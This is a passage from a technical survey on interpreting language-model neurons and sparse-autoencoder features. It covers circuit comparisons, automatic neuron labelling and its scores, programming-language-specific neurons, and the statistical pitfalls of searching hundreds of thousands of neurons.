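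Templeton and colleagues compared a random sample of features from the 1-million-feature dictionary with every neuron in the earlier layers. For 82 per cent of the sampled features, no neuron had a correlation with the feature above 0.3. The addition feature therefore probably has no close match among single neurons, though a small group of neurons might together do what it does.

### Neuron circuits as small as dictionary circuits

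Arora and colleagues took up that question in a paper they released in January 2026 and revised in June. They compared circuits made of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with circuits made of features from Llama Scope, a public collection of dictionaries. The model's task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have", in four types of sentence. For each type, they used 300 pairs of sentences to find the circuit and 40 other pairs to test it.

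They scored each circuit by the logit of the right verb minus that of the wrong one. As in the arithmetic study by Naganna and colleagues, faithfulness measures how well the circuit works when everything else in the comparison is set to its average activation. Completeness measures how much of the logit difference remains when the circuit itself is set to its average activation. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

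Two changes made the neurons competitive:

- Earlier comparisons had used the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, as Wilam did in *CSP-Atlas*. Arora and colleagues used the activations inside the blocks, which gave circuits about 100 times smaller. The activation function acts on each of these separately, but not on the outputs.
- They replaced the usual way of ranking units, integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several steps between two inputs. Their alternative, RelP, treats the model's non-linear operations as linear for the input at hand and needs only one backward pass, where their version of integrated gradients needed ten.

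With integrated gradients, neuron circuits were somewhat larger than dictionary circuits. With RelP, they were about the same size, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores. Results from two Gemma 2 models supported the same conclusion.

A second experiment is more relevant to the question of names. Arora and colleagues asked the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B 50 questions about state capitals, such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. For the Dallas question, they found 257 influential neurons and sorted the 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's first choice. Changing the activation of one neuron in layer 23 was enough to switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

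These results weaken the case for using an autoencoder by default, but they don't show that neurons are as easy to name as autoencoder features. A circuit of 200 neurons can be compact even if every neuron in it also responds to a dozen other things, and the researchers chose the 23 neurons because the neurons' descriptions made sense. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Agreement is also a simpler property than "calls a function that adds", and nobody has yet shown a comparably small set of neurons for the latter.

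Studies that favour dictionaries need the same scrutiny of what they call a neuron. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) measured how well each unit's activations separate concepts in Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model. Larger dictionaries had less overlap between concepts. But the "neurons" in the comparison are coordinates of the hidden state, which have no activation function, so we can't use the result to compare dictionaries with feed-forward neurons.

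### Dictionary features for correct and faulty code

Most of the available tests on code concern whether a program works, not whether it contains mathematics, but they still show how easily a dictionary feature can be mislabeled.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tahimic and Cheng (2025) searched Gemma-2-2B, a general model, for features that distinguish problems it will solve from problems it will fail. They read the activations just before the model began its answer to each of about 1,000 short Python problems. The best feature for predicting failure had a precision of 0.703, a recall of 0.985 and an F1 of 0.821, which they describe as reliable. But if 70 per cent of the programs were wrong, flagging every program would give an F1 of 0.82. The AUROC, which doesn't depend on this proportion, was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The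 feature also responded to foreign-language tokens, and they conclude that autoencoders don't fully solve polysemanticity.

Their interventions also produced mixed results. Adding the direction of a "correct code" feature fixed 4.04 per cent of the wrong programs but broke 14.66 per cent of the correct ones. Removing that direction from the model's weights broke 83.6 per cent of the correct programs, compared with 19.0 per cent for a control feature, so the model clearly depends on it. The feature they had selected for "incorrect code" promoted variants of the word "eight", and adding its direction filled the programs with repeated 8s. Although this feature had passed a statistical test for incorrect code, it seems much better described as a feature for the number eight.

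In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful for Java Function Bug Detection?*, Melo, Mamede and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on dictionary features from GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2B, which are also general models. Their best F1 was 0.89, higher than the scores of code and text models they had trained for the task. That score comes from a test set of about 36 functions, a fifth of a dataset with a faulty and a repaired function for each of 90 bugs. The best scores on two other datasets were 0.76 and 0.67. We also can't tell from this comparison whether dictionary features contain more usable information than the same model's neurons.

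### Objections, replies and the choice of unit

Some objections concern what the dictionary leaves out. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in Claude's activations, so they missed up to 35 per cent. Neurons have no such gap because they are part of the model. A larger dictionary can capture more, but 65 per cent of the features in the largest one were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

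In a larger dictionary, an "addition" feature may split into narrower ones for whole numbers, decimals and running totals. Absorption may also occur, where a narrow feature activates instead of the broad one in some cases. For example, the "addition" feature might not activate on `total += 3` because a feature for running totals does. A researcher who looked only at the broad feature would then underestimate how well the model represents addition. Checking which other features are active on the examples it misses, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic, reduces this problem but takes more work.

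Arora and colleagues also point out that supervised methods such as probes, which learn from labelled examples, often outperform dictionaries. But *Position* (2025) argues persuasively that sparse autoencoders are best for discovering unknown concepts. Somebody has to think of a concept before labelling examples of it, and few researchers would have thought to label calls to functions that call functions that add. Once the dictionary has revealed the concept, a probe may still be the better way to detect it.

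Poor steering results may be partly due to bad labels. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) labelled features with annotated datasets instead of asking a language model to describe them, and steering then worked much better than earlier research had found. Steering still didn't fully match telling the model what to write about.

Dictionaries also take more work to set up, because someone has to train one for every layer, while neurons are already part of the model. Public collections have reduced that work. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), for example, provides separate autoencoders for the layers of several Qwen models. For a concept that a researcher can already define, it makes sense to search the neurons first and use a dictionary if no small set of neurons is reliable enough.

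The two versions of `bar` would be a good way to compare neurons with dictionary features directly. A researcher could run many such pairs through an open model that has a public dictionary, then rank the neurons and the features by how much their activation on `bar` differs between the versions. If five neurons identified the adding functions in new programs as well as the best dictionary feature did, the dictionary would have added little for this concept.

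## One GPT-2 neuron with two published labels

After a search finds a neuron, someone has to describe it, and two descriptions of the same neuron can differ in important ways. Neuronpedia publishes two labels for neuron 763 in layer 6 of GPT-2 small, a general model that OpenAI trained on web pages. A user of the site wrote "Math-related function calls in source code and related punctuation marks." GPT-4 Turbo, a later OpenAI model, wrote "code-related elements including indentations, parenthesis, and specific operators."

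If the user's label is correct, this neuron responds to mathematical content in code, but if GPT-4 Turbo's is correct, it responds to syntax and is active on mathematics only because formulas in code contain many parentheses and operators. Neuronpedia shows no score for either label and no text that activates the neuron, so visitors cannot tell which is correct.

### Inputs that would separate the labels

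These are the activations that each label leads us to expect, not measurements:

| Input | User's label | GPT-4 Turbo's label |
|---|---|---|
| `y = math.sqrt(x)` | Active on `sqrt` and probably on the parentheses | Active on the parentheses, perhaps on `=` |
| `print(name)` | Inactive | Active on the parentheses |
| `17 + 25 = 42`, in ordinary prose | Inactive | Unclear, because it has operators but isn't code |
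| `\frac{a}{b}` | Inactive | Unclear, because LaTeX is code of a sort but this has braces, not parentheses |
| `for name in names:` and an indented `last = name` | Inactive | Active on the indentation |

The two labels predict different activity on the `print` call and the loop, so these examples can distinguish between them. The `math.sqrt` call, which most people would try first, is a poor test because both labels predict some activity on it. If the neuron were active on the equation and the LaTeX formula, the user's label would be too narrow, and "mathematical notation" might be a better one.

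The cleanest test compares the neuron's activity on the same token, the opening parenthesis, in `math.sqrt(` and `print(`. Only the first call has a module name and a dot, so it makes sense to include `os.listdir(`, which has both but lists files. Activity only after `math.sqrt` would favour the user's label, while equal activity after all three would favour GPT-4 Turbo's. If the neuron is active after all three but most strongly after `math.sqrt`, the user's label describes its strongest activations and GPT-4 Turbo's describes its full range. Anyone could run this test because GPT-2's weights are public.

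Two Neuronpedia labels for a dictionary feature have a similar problem. One is "Physics/scientific equations" and the other covers mathematical expressions and LaTeX-style notation in general. Testing the feature on a LaTeX formula for compound interest would help show which label fits better, since the formula isn't physics. Neuronpedia lists no activating text for this feature either, and reports that it activates on 0.002 per cent of tokens. The tokens whose scores it raises most include `ARRY`, `Peter` and `.IsSuccess`, which support neither label.

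### How a language model writes and scores a label

Neuronpedia gives the method behind GPT-4 Turbo's label as `oai_token-act-pair`. The name appears to refer to a format from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), in which GPT-4 described neurons in GPT-2. The procedure needs two models, an explainer and a simulator, though the same model can do both jobs:

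1. Collect the texts that activate the neuron most strongly.
2. Show them to the explainer as a list of tokens, each paired with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10. The explainer proposes a description.
3. Give the simulator the description and some new text, without the activations. It predicts a value from 0 to 10 for every token. If it assigns a probability of one half to 7 and one half to 9, the prediction is 8.
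4. Compare the predictions with the neuron's real activations.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the two lists of numbers:

r = Σ(pᵢ − p̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √[Σ(pᵢ − p̄)² × Σ(aᵢ − ā)²]

Here pᵢ is the prediction for token i, aᵢ is the real activation, and p̄ and ā are their averages. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

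In an invented example, a neuron has the description "names of mathematical functions". For the four tokens `return`, `math`, `.sqrt` and `(`, the simulator predicts activations of 0, 0, 8 and 4, and the real activations are 0, 2, 10 and 0. Both lists average 3. The numerator is 44 and the denominator is about 54.7, so the score is 0.80, even though the simulator wrongly predicted that the neuron would activate on the parenthesis.

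Real scores were much lower, averaging 0.151 in the OpenAI study, according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 Turbo may do better than the GPT-4 of 2023, but an unscored label from this kind of procedure is a hypothesis at best.

### Descriptions of 458,752 neurons

In work published through the research group Transluce, Choi and colleagues described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of a model used in several of the arithmetic experiments. Its neurons are gated, so they gave each one description for its most positive activations and another for its most negative. For example, one neuron's activation is most negative on places on the American West Coast and most positive on phrases such as "east coast".

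They changed the procedure in three main ways. They marked the active tokens in the text instead of listing a number beside each one, which raised the scores. They trained a small simulator for the task. They also generated 25 descriptions for each set of activations and kept the highest-scoring one.

The benefit of generating several is easy to see in neuron 8883 of layer 31, for which they publish five candidates:

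| Description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" | 0.86 |
| Tokens with particular capital letters, especially A and B | 0.28 |
| Mentions of stability, reliability or quality | 0.08 |
| Specific delimited terms, particularly technical ones | 0.04 |
| Terms related to technical information or official documents | 0.01 |

The same model produced all five for the same neuron. A person skimming the triggers might well have made the third one's mistake too, because "stability" contains "stab". The last two are so vague that they are almost useless for prediction. GPT-4 Turbo's "code-related elements" is a little vague too, though the symbols it lists could be right.

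The whole job cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. To judge the quality, one researcher wrote descriptions for 100 randomly chosen neurons, spending about 3.6 minutes on each. The machine descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55, with the machine descriptions scoring higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

This doesn't quite show that machines describe neurons better than people do. The machine had 25 attempts at each neuron and the human made about three, though the human could revise a description after seeing its score. The simulator had also been trained on machine-written descriptions, so it may have worked better with that style. Choi and colleagues checked this with a larger instruction-following Llama model that hadn't been trained as a simulator. The machine still scored slightly higher, at 0.38 to the human's 0.34, but both scores fell. The size of the drop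 shows that a score depends heavily on the simulator, so scores from different studies aren't comparable.

### What a score of 0.61 leaves out

For a single neuron, a correlation of 0.61 would mean that the predictions account for about 37 per cent of the variation in its activations (0.61² ≈ 0.37), which is far better than chance. But this result applies only to the test texts, which for each neuron were 20 new passages that activated it strongly and five random ones.

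Suppose a neuron is active only on the opening parentheses of mathematical calls, and the test text has 1,000 tokens, 20 of which are such parentheses. Because the text contains no other function calls, such as `print(`, the descriptions "mathematical calls" and "all function calls" lead to identical predictions, and both score 1.

If 20 of the inactive tokens were instead parentheses in calls such as `print(`, the description "all function calls" would be wrong about half of the parentheses it covers. It would still score 0.70, because the simulator would be right about the 960 tokens unrelated to function calls. The user's and GPT-4 Turbo's labels for neuron 763 differ in much the same way. A good score for either label would do little to show which is correct unless the test text included ordinary function calls.

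Choi and colleagues included the random passages to penalise overly broad descriptions, but random web text rarely contains related passages on which the neuron is inactive. After using the descriptions, they concluded that scores should also reflect such passages. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text with no biblical content.

They used a million chatbot conversations and a large sample of web pages, with no separate collection of source code. Some code is present because people ask chatbots for Python, but a different dataset can suggest a different label, as Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

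The score also does not measure how the model uses a neuron. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their descriptions cover only what activates it.

### Checking high-scoring descriptions, and checking the scores

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the OpenAI descriptions in two ways. First they treated each description as a claim that the neuron is active on all text that refers to the concept (perfect recall) and on no other text (perfect precision). Then they changed the neuron's activation to see whether the model's behaviour changed as the description implied. Even the highest-scoring descriptions had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts named.

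For neuron 763, the first test would expand the five inputs to hundreds of mathematical calls and hundreds of other calls. For the second test, a researcher could copy the neuron's activation at the parenthesis in `math.sqrt(` into the same position in `print(`. A model will often predict a quotation mark after `print(` and a number or a variable after `math.sqrt(`. If the copied activation made numbers more likely, that would support the user's label with evidence that no list of triggers could provide. If nothing changed, the neuron might still detect mathematical calls, but researchers would learn little from the label about its role in the model.

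Researchers have also begun to test the scoring methods. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) made massive changes to the data that mark where a concept occurs and checked whether the evaluation scores changed. Many commonly used scores did not, so they can't be used to distinguish a good description from a badly damaged one.

A score based on precision alone can reward a label that is far too broad. For example, a neuron that is active only on mathematical calls has 100 per cent precision for both "mathematical calls" and "code". Recall alone can instead reward a label that covers only a small part of what activates the neuron.

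### Giving one neuron several descriptions

Both labels for neuron 763 could be partly right if the neuron is polysemantic. *NeuronScope*, released in January 2026, is designed for such cases. It first prompts GPT-4o for several broad descriptions of a neuron and splits them into single conditions, such as "active on the symbol `#`". It then groups conditions with similar meanings and keeps one from each group. Finally, it refines each remaining condition in up to five rounds, generating eight versions in each round and keeping the one that best predicts the neuron's activations.

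The experiment covered the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three general models. Neurons received an average of 4.5 to 5.5 descriptions in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.2 to 2.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Rewriting raised the average score by roughly 0.05 to 0.10 (for example, from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama).

That comparison supports the rewriting step but not the use of several descriptions, because both versions of the system used the same number of descriptions. A fairer test of the main idea would compare five descriptions with the best single description on the same text. The paper compares its descriptions with those from Transluce's method for a few neurons, but only qualitatively.

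In one of these comparisons, the older method described a neuron in layer 5 as active on the names of certain American cities, often in connection with a university. *NeuronScope* gave it three descriptions: the token "Rolla" (a city in Missouri), towns known for an institution or event, and towns anywhere in the world in any language. The third description also covers Rolla. All three are guesses about how broad one concept is, so counting them as three unrelated features would be a mistake.

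The system can also drop a description that matters. Neuron 8893 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, discussed earlier, might respond to words such as "Compute", to the `#` symbol or to the start of a comment. The first of its three initial descriptions is entirely about calculation, and so are two of the 16 single conditions. After grouping, six descriptions remain, and none mentions calculation. The grouping step compares the wording of the descriptions and doesn't check them against the neuron's activations, so it removed calculation before anyone had tested whether the neuron responds to it. A researcher looking for mathematical neurons who read only the final list would have skipped this one.

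Some of the final descriptions are also questionable. One says the neuron responds to misplaced or empty pairs of double braces. The system marks active tokens for GPT-4o by enclosing them in double braces, so GPT-4o may well have treated these markers as part of the code. Another says the neuron is most active on the plus sign, particularly where Git, a program that tracks changes to code, uses it to mark added lines. An earlier version of that description was about joining text. Neither use of the sign is addition, but someone searching the descriptions for "plus" might think it was.

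### A "programming" label with word problems at the top

A label can also be a target that a direction was trained to match. This is probably true of a second example, from Stanford NLP's *AxBench* (2025), which compares methods for detecting concepts in models and for steering the models.

One of the neuron's web pages, from Stanford's natural language processing group, has the label "syntax and structure associated with programming code or functions". The page lists nine snippets under "Top Activations". Four contain Python, and the other five are arithmetic word problems in English, about the interest on a savings account, the ages in a family, a bench press, lilies for a table and the price of plastic chairs.

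Whether the label is wrong, as it appears to be, depends on where the direction came from. Stanford NLP doesn't name the model, layer or method on the page. The project's documentation lists its activation viewer among the resources for "supervised dictionaries", which suggests that the page shows a direction from one of these. To build such a dictionary, the researchers start with a list of concepts, generate synthetic text for each one, and train a direction to detect it. The concepts can come from the labels of an existing sparse autoencoder.

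If this is a supervised direction, "programming syntax" names what it was trained to detect, and the word problems show that it learned something else as well, so the researcher should examine the training examples. If the page shows a feature from an ordinary sparse autoencoder, the phrase is a description of the feature's activations. The word problems are then evidence against that description, and the researcher should rewrite the label.

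"Numerical problems" may be a better label, since it fits eight of the nine snippets, while "programming" fits four. Three of the four Python examples are about numbers too: a sequence in which each term is five times the last, the mean of three numbers, and the third-largest element of a list. Eight of the nine snippets also include the start of the model's answer, so the direction might respond to the start of a worked solution. That can't be the whole explanation, because many of the snippets further down the page include the start of answers to questions about football teams and sourdough bread.

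Samples from seven more ranges are listed below the top nine, apparently ordered from stronger to weaker activations. The sixth range includes a request for a Python program that implements a stack. If the label "programming syntax" were accurate, we would expect that request to rank well above the text that mentions lilies.

On a companion page with the label "mathematical terms or concepts related to operations and numbers", Stanford NLP lists nine worked word problems at the top. These seem to fit the label, but several name the operation in stiff prose, such as "we conduct a subtraction" or "the additive operation". A plainer solution, about how many pages a boy still has to read, appears only in the fifth range, as does a Python function about the Goldbach conjecture on prime numbers. The direction may respond to sentences that name operations, and much less to calculation or mathematical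 code. If a language model wrote the training examples and tended to express "mathematical terms" in this style, a supervised direction could easily have learned the style.

To test both directions, a researcher could compare answers to the same calculation written in plain prose, in formal prose that names each operation, and in Python. Adding a Python task without numbers, such as reversing a string, would help distinguish a response to code from a response to calculation. If the "programming" direction activated strongly on both Python answers and weakly on both prose answers, that would support its label.

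## Ruling out other explanations: programming language, rare concepts and large searches

A neuron can pass a search for mathematical content for reasons that have little to do with mathematics. It may respond to Python, and look mathematical because most of the researcher's formulas came from Python files. It may respond to so much other text that formulas, which are rare, account for only a small share of its activations. Or it may match the labels by chance, as some neurons can when a search covers several hundred thousand of them.

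### Neurons that follow the programming language

In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues looked for neurons tied to a single language. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and CodeLlama 7B on files in 11 programming languages and on English Wikipedia articles. CodeLlama 7B is the general model Llama 2 trained on another 500 billion tokens from a code-heavy dataset.

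For each neuron, the researchers measured how often it is active in each language. They divided these rates by their total, which gives each language a share p, and calculated the entropy of the shares:

H = −Σ p log p

Entropy is low when one language has most of the activity. Here are three invented neurons and three languages:

| Neuron | Active in Python | Active in Java | Active in English | Entropy |
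|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0.39 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0.95 |
| C | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.10 |

They kept the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy. A neuron also had to be active more than about 53 per cent of the time in at least one language (55 per cent in Llama 3.1). This rule would exclude a neuron that activates only on equations, because equations fill far less than half of a typical source file. So a candidate's absence from these lists doesn't show that it is independent of the language.

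The researchers then zeroed about 400 neurons per language and measured the change in perplexity. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1:

| Neurons removed | Rise on that language | Largest rise on another language |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 1.00 | 0.16 (Rust) |
| PHP | 0.64 | 0.26 (Python) |
| English | 0.58 | 0.13 (JavaScript) |
| Python | 0.40 | 0.21 (Ruby) |
| C++ | 0.23 | 0.32 (C) |
| C# | 0.17 | 0.11 (Go) |
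| Java | 0.07 | 0.09 (JavaScript) |

Kargaran and colleagues describe the effects on other languages as negligible at this setting. That seems fair for Go, but removing the C++ neurons harmed C more than C++. For Java and C#, removing more neurons did little to separate either language from the others. The researchers also compared the model's internal states for 581 code snippets, each written in the same seven languages, and found that Java and C# resembled the other languages most. Their explanation is that a language with many close relatives shares its neurons with them, which makes neurons specific to that language very hard to isolate.

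In CodeLlama, removing a programming language's neurons raised perplexity on that language by at most 0.15, and only the English neurons stood out clearly. Kargaran and colleagues suspect the extra training on code led the languages to share neurons, though they say this should be tested on other models.

### Python neurons that JavaScript also needs

Yin and colleagues did find language-specific neurons in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a model specialised for code, so training on code doesn't always prevent a model from having them. They used the score and the 1.5-times rule described earlier, set a minimum score, and took the top 1 per cent of the neurons that passed.

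The neurons they removed made up less than 0.4 per cent of either model for any one language. The table compares the change in the rate of solved programming problems with the change after removing equally many random neurons, which stands in brackets:

| Neurons removed | Tested on | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | C++ | −85.9% (−34.6%) | −49.2% (−7.7%) |
| C++ | Java | −35.8% (−14.8%) | −23.8% (−0.8%) |
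| Python | Python | −82.9% (−18.4%) | −42.9% (−28.6%) |
| Python | JavaScript | −77.6% (−8.9%) | −1.2% (−16.1%) |
| Go | Go | −87.7% (−5.3%) | −94.0% (−18.7%) |
| Go | Python | −3.9% (+3.9%) | −7.1% (−12.7%) |

In Llama, the "Python" neurons are almost as important for JavaScript as for Python, although all of them passed the 1.5-times rule. Removing Qwen's "Python" neurons hardly affected JavaScript. The same method can therefore label neurons well in one model and too narrowly in another. Small changes in score are weak evidence, since removing 315 random neurons raised Llama's Java score by 8.6 per cent and lowered its C++ score by 10.3 per cent.

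The two studies got different results with the entropy method. When Yin and colleagues applied it to Llama-3.1-8B, removing the "Python" neurons cut Python performance by only 7.7 per cent but JavaScript performance by 36.4 per cent. In the same model, Kargaran and colleagues had found a much larger effect on Python than on JavaScript. But Kargaran and colleagues compared 12 languages instead of five, removed fewer neurons and measured perplexity, which can rise slightly without stopping a model from writing a working program. Neither study tested mathematics separately.

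An equation neuron that works across programming languages seems more likely to be in the middle layers. In Llama 3.1, the neurons that the entropy method selected for just one language were mostly in layers 29 to 31, close to the output. Yin and colleagues found that the model's internal states differed least in layers 8 to 15 when they replaced variable names with random strings or compared the same function in two languages. In Qwen, the corresponding layers were 31 to 43. However, these similarity figures are averages over whole functions, and a middle layer can still contain Python neurons.

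### Varying the language and the equation separately

A researcher can check a candidate by testing equations and other text both inside and outside Python. Suppose a neuron has these average activations (invented, like all those in this test):

| | Equation | No equation |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Outside Python | 0.4 (LaTeX) | 0.2 (prose) |

Someone who compared only the Python equations with the prose would find 4.0 against 0.2, a twentyfold difference, and might well call this an equation neuron. The full table shows otherwise. The effect of Python is the average of the top row minus the average of the bottom row:

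(4.0 + 3.6) / 2 − (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 3.8 − 0.3 = 3.5

The effect of equations is the average of the left column minus the average of the right:

(4.0 + 0.4) / 2 − (3.6 + 0.2) / 2 = 2.2 − 1.9 = 0.3

Python has more than ten times the effect of equations. With thousands of tokens in each cell, the 0.3 effect of equations could still be statistically significant, but it would be far too small to justify the label "equation neuron".

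Averages can also hide a neuron that needs both properties:

| Python equation | Other Python | LaTeX equation | Prose | Effect of Python | Effect of equations | Likely label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 0.3 | Python |
| 4.0 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.5 | Equations |
| 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.85 | 1.95 | Equations in Python |

An equation raises the last neuron's activation by 3.7 in Python but by only 0.2 in other text. The researcher should report the effect of equations separately for each kind of text, because otherwise the neuron appears to respond moderately to Python and moderately to equations.

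The four cells don't rule out every other explanation, so the test, like the probes, also needs LaTeX without mathematics, such as a citation. A neuron that responds to Python may respond to code in general, so other programming languages are worth adding. JavaScript and Ruby would be good choices for Llama 3.1, because removing its Python neurons also hurt its performance on those languages, and Java would be a useful contrast. The expression `b * h` is valid in all four languages, so the researcher can keep the formula and change only the code around it. The formula should also appear in a comment, since many of Pythia's code neurons were inactive in comments.

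The same design works for ablation. If removing the neuron raises the prediction error about equally on all Python code, the model uses the neuron for Python. If the error rises on equations in every language but hardly changes on other code, "equation neuron" is a much better label.

### How rarity lowers precision

A neuron that passes the crossed test can still have low precision. Suppose 1 per cent of the tokens in a collection are mathematical, and a neuron activates on 90 per cent of those and on 2 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 tokens, it gives these results:

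- There are 1,000 mathematical tokens, and the neuron activates on 900 of them.
- There are 99,000 other tokens, and it activates on 1,980 of them.
- Its precision is 900 / (900 + 1,980), or about 31 per cent.

Now suppose the researcher builds a balanced test with 1,000 mathematical tokens and 1,000 others. The neuron activates on 900 of the mathematical tokens and 20 of the others, so its precision is 900 / 920, or about 98 per cent. The neuron has not changed, and its recall is 90 per cent in both cases.

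The general formula is:

precision = rs / [rs + f(1 − s)]

Here r is the recall, f is the share of other tokens on which the neuron activates, and s is the share of tokens that are mathematical. With r at 90 per cent and f at 2 per cent, precision depends heavily on the text:

| Share of mathematical tokens | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

The same neuron could have very high precision in a collection of numerical code and very low precision in the code of a web server. A researcher who has tested the neuron on balanced data can use the formula to estimate its precision on ordinary text, if the negative examples resemble that text.

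To reach 90 per cent precision when 1 per cent of tokens are mathematical, this neuron would have to activate on only about 0.1 per cent of the others. Testing 1,000 non-mathematical tokens isn't enough to establish this. A neuron that activates on 0.3 per cent of non-mathematical tokens has a 5 per cent chance of staying inactive on all 1,000 if they are independent (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), and its precision on the full collection would be only 75 per cent. Almost every token in a source file is a negative example, so there is little reason to stop at 1,000.

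### Scores that hardly change when the labels do

Rarity also affects the choice of score. In the collection of 100,000 tokens, the neuron classifies 97.9 per cent correctly, but a neuron that never activates would classify 99 per cent correctly. The first neuron's F1 is 0.46 on this collection and would be 0.94 on the balanced test.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scoring methods by damaging the concept labels. They either removed a random half of the positive labels or added random positive labels until there were twice as many. A useful score should fall in both cases, because the neuron no longer matches the labels as well.

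Removing half the mathematical labels from the example lowers accuracy only from 97.9 to 97.5 per cent, but lowers F1 from 0.46 to 0.27. Oikarinen and colleagues found a similar problem in real image and language models. Accuracy failed both checks because the many inputs with neither the concept nor an activation dominate it. F1, Pearson correlation and three other scores passed both. Most of the failures disappeared in simulations with common concepts, so rarity was the main cause.

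Correlation passed only when the test inputs were a representative sample. It failed when half the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly and half were random; with that mix, it often didn't fall when the labels became too broad. OpenAI's scores for automatic labels used this kind of sample, and the Transluce scores used a similar one with even more strongly activating inputs. A high score on such a sample is therefore weak evidence that a neuron responds specifically to mathematics.

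### What a search finds by chance

Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons. Suppose a researcher tests each one for a link with equations, using a test that wrongly passes 0.1 per cent of unrelated neurons. If none of them responds to equations, the expected number that pass is still:

458,752 × 0.001 ≈ 459

A paper could draw all its examples from those 459. With the common threshold of 5 per cent, the number would be about 22,900. Even if the model had 100 real equation neurons and the stricter test found them all, they would make up only 18 per cent of the list. The base-rate problem described for rare tokens also applies to rare neurons.

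*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a brain-imaging study in which the standard analysis found responses to social situations in a dead salmon. The paper deliberately repeats the mistake with an untrained BERT model, whose weights are random. An uncorrected test on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still found directions that correlated with whether a review was positive.

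### Testing on new text

The simplest protection is to choose neurons on one set of text and test them on another. If 459 neurons pass the first test by chance, we would expect about 459 × 0.001, or 0.5, to pass again on independent text. The second score is also a fairer estimate of a neuron's quality, because the highest score in a large search is usually partly due to luck and tends to fall on new text.

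The data used to select neurons has to be separate from the data used to test them. GitHub projects copy code from one another, so a researcher who splits the data by line could easily test a neuron on formulas that helped to select it. It is safer to split by project and remove duplicates. The test set also stops being new data if the researcher repeatedly checks results on it and adjusts the search until a neuron passes.

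Oikarinen and colleagues recommend the same separation for written labels, so that a description based on the text that activates a neuron is scored on different text. But testing on new text from the same source doesn't distinguish a response to equations from a response to Python. If most of the equations in both sets were in Python, a neuron that responds to Python would pass both tests.

### Shuffling the labels

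Shuffled labels show how high a search can score when there is nothing to find. The procedure might go like this:

1. Score every neuron against the real labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the samples of text, so that "equation" falls on random samples. Score every neuron again and record only the highest score.
3. Repeat step 2, for example 99 times.
4. For each neuron, count the shuffles whose highest score was at least as high as the neuron's real score. Add 1 to this count and divide by the number of shuffles plus 1. The result is the neuron's p-value.

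If a neuron scores 0.62 and the best score in 99 shuffles is 0.35, its p-value is 1/100. Because the score from each shuffle is the highest among all 458,752 neurons, the comparison already accounts for the size of the search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that even 20 shuffles can give a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is about 0.048.

It is better to shuffle the labels of whole lines or expressions than those of single tokens, because neighbouring tokens tend to have similar activations. The shuffle should also stay within each language. If equations are common in the Python samples and rare in the prose, shuffling all the labels together breaks the link between equations and Python, and a neuron that responds to Python in general will easily score higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. Shuffling the Python labels only among Python samples preserves that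 link, so the neuron has to distinguish equations from other Python to pass.

### Correcting for the number of tests

A researcher who already has a p-value for each neuron can instead use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 458,752 neurons and an overall 5 per cent risk of even one false positive, each neuron needs a p-value below about 0.0000001. Reaching that value by shuffling each neuron's labels separately would take more than nine million shuffles per neuron, which is a good reason to record the best score in each shuffle instead.

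The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the neurons that pass. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the kth with k × α / m, where α is the chosen rate and m the number of tests, and keeps everything up to the last one that is small enough. With five p-values and a rate of 5 per cent:

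| p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit | Bonferroni limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.012 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.025 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 0.200 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.600 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

Benjamini–Hochberg keeps the first three, while Bonferroni keeps only the first. A few false positives are acceptable in a list of candidates for further testing, but Bonferroni, the stricter correction, is more suitable for a claim about one particular "equation neuron".

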